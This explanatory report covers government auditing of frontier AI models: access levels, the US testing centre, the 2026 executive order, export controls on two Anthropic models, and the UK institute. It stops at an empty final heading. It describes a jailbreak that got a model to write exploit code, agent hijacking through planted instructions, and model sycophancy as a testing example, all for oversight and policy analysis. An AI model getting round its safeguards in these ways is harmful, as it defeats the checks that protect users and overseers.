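# Government auditing of advanced AI models: legal authority, capacity and how critical frontier systems are

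## What a government audit of an AI model involves

In a government audit of advanced AI, public institutions, or auditors they appoint or supervise, examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. These *frontier models* are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of ability of their time, such as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments want to know whether such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether its developer has it under control. The United States and the United Kingdom run institutes that test models with the developers' consent. The European Union has legal powers over developers, and China requires a security assessment before a model is released to the public. Experts disagree about how thorough these checks need to be, especially whether frontier models need the kind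 of scrutiny that states give nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices.

### An imagined audit

Suppose a company has finished training a new model and plans to release it in two months. A government institute asks to examine it first, and the two sides agree on three questions: whether the model could give real help to a novice who wants to break into a computer network, whether the company followed its own written safety policy when it decided on the release, and whether an intruder could effectively take the model by stealing its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training.

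The institute's staff spend the first week choosing a set of hacking exercises, writing down how they will mark them, and deciding in advance what score would worry them. Engineers then connect the exercises to the model, which takes longer than expected. In the first results, the model declines a third of the exercises, and the testers cannot tell whether it is unable to do them or has only learned to refuse. They ask the company for a *helpful-only* version, a copy without the training that teaches refusal. That copy solves most of the exercises the public version had declined.

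Meanwhile, two colleagues read the company's risk assessments and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. They interview the people who attended and trace the decision from the first memo to the final signature. Others visit the offices to check who can access the servers that hold the model's weights.

The team then judges what it has found and decides whether it needs more tests. It sends the company a draft to check for factual errors and writes its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the report give the scope of the audit, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, how much confidence the conclusions deserve, the conditions under which they hold, and recommendations. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full text, and the public would receive a redacted version. The paper's sample conclusions are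 narrow. In one, an auditor states only that three weeks of queries through the model's programming interface turned up no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding covers only the version of the model that was tested, and the company may change the model soon afterwards.

Real examinations are often less thorough than this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one week. In a week, testers can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit lasting a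 few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more, though they stress that these are loose guesses.

### Audit, evaluation and certification

Running the hacking exercises is an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an *audit*, which is broader, someone other than the developer's own product team checks claims or conduct against a rule or standard and reaches a judgment, and evaluations may supply part of the evidence. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives a general definition that is not specific to AI. It defines an audit as obtaining information about something and assessing it objectively to determine "the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled". According to a note in the document, the requirements have to exist before the audit begins, so that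 the auditor knows what information to obtain.

*Certification* is a formal decision that a product or firm meets stated requirements, often as a condition of sale or operation. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats the ISO/IEC definition, "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". In the imagined audit, the institute reports its findings but does not certify the model, and the company can release it without the institute's approval.

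Much of what researchers call AI auditing fails the ISO/IEC test because nobody has set the requirement to audit against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, lists three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an assessment of the whole system and its risks. Fewer than 5% of the studies it reviewed refer to an established standard or certification, and more than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. By this measure, an institute that tests a model for knowledge of weapons, without an agreed limit on how much is acceptable, has carried out an evaluation rather than an audit, even if it acts in an official capacity.

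Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory evaluations and monitoring as auditing. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" to mean the assessment that auditors run on the model during an audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) calls work that covers both a firm's processes and its technology "assurance", partly because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong.

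The phrase "government AI audit" can also mean an audit of the government's own AI, which is outside the scope of this report because an audit of a frontier model examines the developer. Most states have an audit office that checks how the government spends money and runs its programmes, and these offices now examine the government's AI too. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers how federal agencies buy AI. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) wrote with its counterparts in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, is a guide to auditing algorithms in public administration.

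### What auditors examine

Stein and colleagues drew on nine existing audit regimes to divide the audit of an AI developer into three parts: the firm's governance, its security, and the model.

In a governance audit, the auditors mostly read documents and interview staff. They check whether the firm has a working system for identifying risks, and they find out who is responsible for what, which thresholds should stop a release, and what happens in an emergency. They may also examine how the firm selects its training data. People trained in compliance can do most of this, and many of them have done similar work in other industries.

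Security audits cover the protection of the model's weights and other secrets, from network defences to door locks. They need security professionals, who already have experience from other fields.

People with the skills to test the model itself are scarce. The simplest tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, which machine-learning engineers run. *Adversarial tests*, in which the tester tries to make the model misbehave or reveal a hidden ability, require people who understand both the model and the danger. A good engineer who knows no virology, for example, will not recognise a useful answer about viruses. Studies of a model's effects on its users and on society require social scientists. One type, the *uplift study*, measures how much better people perform a task with the model than without it.

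Every audit, like the imagined one, requires someone to develop a method, collect evidence and judge that evidence. Different people can do each of these steps. A government could write a benchmark, let the company run it, and judge the results itself. That would save public money, but the government would have to trust that the company tested the right model and reported every run.

Some risks show up only when auditors consider the objects together. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company from one part of it. For example, an auditor who tests a public model and finds it harmless has learned little about a stronger model that the company uses only internally.

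### Levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. *White-box* access gives the auditor all of the internals, including the weights and the *activations* (the numbers that pass through the network while it works on an input), and the ability to train the model further. The paper adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results. A full audit of the firm also requires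 access to staff, minutes, logs, usage data and premises.

Black-box access is enough to establish that a model can do something, such as write working attack code, which no policy document could establish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. But testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so finding nothing may just mean that they did not try the right one.

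Grey-box access helps auditors measure rare failures. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer to a certain question once in 100,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, yet a failure that rare still happens often in a model that handles millions of conversations. An auditor who can read the scores that the model assigns to every possible next word can calculate the answer's probability without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues argue that such scores generally allow more accurate estimates of what a model can do and tends to do than repeated sampling does.

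With white-box access, an auditor can look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to pander to the user, and ask whether a model treats people differently once they say they are conservative or liberal. A black-box tester can compare sample conversations and report that none showed a slant, while a white-box auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no usable representation of the user's politics, in which case it cannot pander to them. This is better evidence than sample conversations, but not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

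An auditor cannot answer some questions from a model's weights alone. One is whether the developer trained the model on images of child abuse. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found such material, which others had overlooked. Another question is whether the managers who approved a release had already seen a bad test result. To find out, an auditor needs to read the meeting minutes and interview the people who attended.

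Researchers draw the lines between these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count *fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples, as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues place its ordinary form under grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also include reading the model's written reasoning in black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from a government's report of "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the developer provided.

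Developers have reason to limit access, because the more an auditor sees of a system, the easier it becomes for the auditor to rebuild it. The company can instead run the auditor's analysis on its own servers and return only the results, or have the auditor work in a secure room on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors work on site. A newer method protects both sides' secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a non-governmental institute that promotes AI auditing. Both parties approved the code, and then the encrypted test questions and model weights went into a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer, so Google did not see the questions and AVERI did not see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its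 own private questions. However, Flash-Lite is a small model, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought that such tools had to become more efficient at large computations before developers could rely on them at scale.

### Who does the auditing

Stein and colleagues sort auditors by who selects and controls them, and describe what each type is usually good and bad at.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
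|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to the public | Slow to expand | Has to build it, and tends to do so when the public cares about the issue | Security clearances and legal mandates |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Needs to satisfy the government to win the next contract | Slow public tendering | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | Has a reason to be lenient, so that the developer hires it again | Flexible private market | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
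| Internal auditor | Serves the company's interests | Available at once | Knows the product | Already inside |

These are ideal types. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for instance because they also sell consulting. Hiring an outsider does not by itself make a check independent. ISO/IEC classifies work by a consultant who acts for a company and under its control as "first-party", the same category as the company's examination of itself.

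Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones because private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster, and because spreading the work among them makes politically motivated investigations less likely. These advantages address the public body's problem with resources well, but they don't remove the private auditor's reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and find sources of income other than the companies they audit.

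### Authority, capacity, access and criticality

Four tests make it possible to compare one government's arrangements with another's, or with those of a nuclear or aviation regulator.

*Authority* is the legal power to demand information, enter premises, require changes or stop a release. The imagined audit depended on the helpful-only copy. If the company had refused to supply it, an institute without authority could only have recorded the refusal. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat a refusal without good reason as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do, but this would not by itself delay a release.

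*Capacity* means staff, money, computing power and expertise. An agency gains little from a legal right to inspect a model's activations if it employs nobody who can interpret them.

*Access* is what the auditors get to see, and for how long. Auditors can have access without legal authority, since companies often open their models voluntarily, but those companies can also withdraw it.

*Criticality* measures how independent an audit needs to be. It rises with the possible harm to third parties, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying the developer's claims, and the sensitivity of the information the auditor will handle. It can differ between two audits of the same model. A standard multiple-choice benchmark is cheap to run and reveals little sensitive information, whereas searching for prompts that get a model to help with a nerve agent is expensive and produces results that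 should not be published. For frontier models, the possible harm is the hardest of these factors to determine. In 2024, Stein and colleagues found that it was disputed, with scenarios ranging from fairly minor harm to catastrophe.

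## The United States: a testing centre with expertise but no legal powers

The US government tests frontier models through a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes as a turn from "safety" towards "innovation". The name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried the new term by 30 September, and by mid-October the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

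Under all three names, the centre has tested models with the developers' consent and has had no power to compel them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. It also points out that neither the AI companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to the centre. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, made a company withdraw two models within hours, even though the centre had no legal power to audit them.

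### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements let the centre examine models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often hand over versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so that testers can tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

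All of this concerns the model, and NIST's announcement mentions no right to read a company's risk assessments, interview the managers who approve a release or inspect the servers that hold the weights. On that description, the centre could run the hacking exercises from the imagined audit but not the rest of it.

The announcement did not stay up for long. White House officials told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

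### How the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). DeepSeek publishes the weights for anyone to download, so the centre needed no agreement with the company.

They committed to a set of benchmarks in advance so that they could not choose tests based on the results. The nine benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, so developers could hardly have trained their models on the questions. One was a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the other was PortBench, the centre's own test of how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

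The staff then ran the model on rented cloud chips, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. Because a wrong setting can make a good model look bad, they checked that they could reproduce DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test. For tasks that take many steps, they controlled the software that lets a model act as an agent and the amount of text it could process, so that no model had an advantage. The budget was one million weighted *tokens* (a token is a short piece of text) for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half that for a benchmark of software repairs.

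To combine the scores, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations, *item response theory*, and treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the record of passes and failures, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It reports ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

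| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
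| Estimated ability, all nine benchmarks | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek, which means its odds of success on a given task are more than 12 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures had put the model level with American models that were about two months old. The centre placed it eight months behind, near GPT-5. Most of the difference comes from the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points or more. It trails by at most seven points on the other six benchmarks. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, but those tests may also have become too easy to separate strong models, since every model scored 90% or more in mathematics. The scores fit both explanations. The hacking result is also less certain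 because the centre estimated DeepSeek's score from part of the challenges.

The centre did not set a level of hacking ability that would be too high. It ranked the model and compared its running costs with those of a similar American one, which is useful to a government that wants to know how far ahead its own companies are. By the ISO/IEC definition, this work is still an evaluation and not an audit. Some of the centre's evaluations cover more than ability. In 2025 NIST reported that agents built on earlier DeepSeek models were far more susceptible to *hijacking* than agents built on leading American models. In hijacking, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

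### Money, staff and leadership

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. At the prices Brundage and colleagues guessed, $10 million would pay for about ten deep audits a year if the centre spent it on nothing else.

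Sources differ on how much more money the British institute has. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both ratios imply a similar British budget, about $90 million (six times $15 million) or $80 million (eight times $10 million), so they differ mostly over whether to count the American loan.

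Low pay makes the shortage worse. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the centre to recruit them for "tours of duty" and agreed it could use more money.

By July 2026, the centre had also lost three leaders in about a year. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Straight Arrow News attributes his removal to his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. When AP reported in November, the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

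A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop, he proposed that figure as an amendment and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact amount. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stop such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

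The bill would protect the centre from a hostile administration better than an informal mandate does, and a stable office might attract better staff. It would not require developers to submit models, but it calls for a study of whether the centre should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some members of the committee have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth, which can conflict with finding a product unsafe.

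### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second route for testing models and put security agencies in charge of it. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the process. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

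The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, along with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will use it early. The threshold does not take biological weapons into account, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

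The government has access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with the trusted partners. That is about 21 working days, so the American maximum is close to the minimum in the EU's code of practice. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. The June text shortened the period to 30 days.

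The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using the section as the basis for a licensing scheme. It is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that National Law Review (2026) describes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

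Critics attacked the voluntary design from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it would stay voluntary in practice.

A few days after the signing, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. According to the Journal story in the Hindustan Times, testing continued internally, but some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI defended the centre and called for it to get more resources.

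The halt was partial. On 23 July NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on another Chinese model, which the centre had tested with its British counterpart. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no active defenders and had been built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

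Members of both parties asked for publication to resume. On 30 June, the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, announced his letter calling for the centre to publish its research on frontier AI models again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

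### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including those in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

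#### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, which lets its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tell a company privately that a particular transaction now requires a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. It had never used one to bar all foreigners worldwide from a product.

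Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

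Neither fits easily. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers in the United States. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The provision on military intelligence concerns certain countries, but the letter applied to Canadians as well as Russians.

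In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal theory at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might meet that definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The government could also argue that a foreign laboratory might obtain the technology indirectly by training its own model on Fable's answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules for releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

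Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, with the legal question still unsettled.

#### What evidence the government had

The trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

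Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a request to read one codebase and repair its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

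Anthropic later repeated the tests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models and described the comparison, so others with the Amazon report could check it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the department to lift the restrictions.

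The government never published anything comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He was referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the testing centre's job. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, because an is-informed letter does not require the consultation that a normal licence application does.

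#### What the centre's tests contributed

Transformer gives the centre a much smaller role than Kessler's answer, which makes it sound like the source of the decision. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The test results seem to have had little influence on a contest among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

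The centre had a clearer role in bringing the models back. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place on 12 June, whose supposed weakness had led to the order. The centre's public reports have been halted, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of its findings.

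#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", though he did not explain in the letter what made them appropriate. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

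Under the terms described in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic also promised expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to those models' safeguards, staff to work beside government testers and a significant amount of computing power. The centre had no legal right to demand any of this, and Anthropic agreed to it just after spending 18 days without its best products.

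### Stopping a model without auditing it

By the end of June the administration could slow a release without sending a letter. OpenAI showed officials what its new model, GPT-5.6, could do before the launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes it as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. The administration later approved the wider release, and according to Transformer the centre again had only a marginal role in the decision.

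OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, but it had seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. That probably overstates it, because a licensing system would apply to every developer, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. There was also no published rule on what a developer had to do to avoid losing its models as Anthropic had.

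So a government can stop a model that it has no power to audit, and can do it in an afternoon, but export controls have limits. The June letter covered only foreign persons. It led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell who its users were. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. The letter also did not prevent Anthropic from training a stronger model or letting its American staff use the existing ones. Export controls are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, since copies can then circulate anywhere.

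The bigger weakness is in deciding when to start and stop using the power. An agency with a right to documents and test results could have asked Anthropic for its safeguard tests before 12 June, compared Fable's answers with those of other models, and ordered a fix for the one technique. The Commerce Department instead imposed a licence requirement on the whole product and negotiated afterwards. It announced no test that Fable had failed or would have to pass. If the unstated standard was that nobody should be able to jailbreak a model, no developer could meet it, as both Anthropic and Reddie point out.

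There is a reasonable case for acting first. If officials believe that strangers can get a working cyberweapon from a public model, they cannot wait a month for a careful evaluation, and by Sacks's account they had already asked Anthropic to act. But the case depends on the danger being real, and the government released no evidence that it was. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the White House had chosen a voluntary review process only ten days earlier, then used the fastest and least accountable instrument it had. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress has to provide the standards if Washington intends to switch models on and off.

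### An unpublished framework and a closer White House

The framework that the June order called for was ready by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The article expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Companies came to Washington to review it on 4 August. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

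A government has good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to do well on them. It is less clear why the procedure must also be secret. A small developer that was not at the meeting cannot easily decide whether to take part when it has not read the procedure, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats two similar models alike. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) raised a related complaint about the standards that officials had used for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

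In October the administration moved to bring the centre closer to the White House. According to a report summarised by Reuters and carried by CNA, three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November AP reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

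Supporters of the change think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support their case, because the centre had tested Fable 5 but the people who decided what to do about the model apparently took little notice. Those people would at least find it easier to consult staff who work beside them.

Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and sidelines privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Their worry has some basis, because Cairncross, one of the two men to whom the centre's officials would report, was among those who had told it to stop publishing, and the public cannot hold the centre to account for findings it does not see.

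## The United Kingdom: a larger institute that relies on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as the American centre, with several times the money and staff. It has continued to publish its findings, and one of its leaders also advises the prime minister. But like the American centre, it lacks legal power, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to hold their models back.

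### Origins, money and staff

The institute grew out of the first major AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in Munich. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the science department (DSIT), lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leaves out bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, although the same announcement gave it a new team on criminal misuse.

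AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, close to what the American comparisons imply. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now lists more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the total at about 100 employees, so the technical share is uncertain.

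The institute has hired from the companies it tests, which the US government struggles to do. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

The institute may receive more money. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces £500 million from the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for the institute.

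By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The American centre counts evaluations, not systems, and one system can be evaluated several times, so the two totals do not show which body has done more.

### From access to findings

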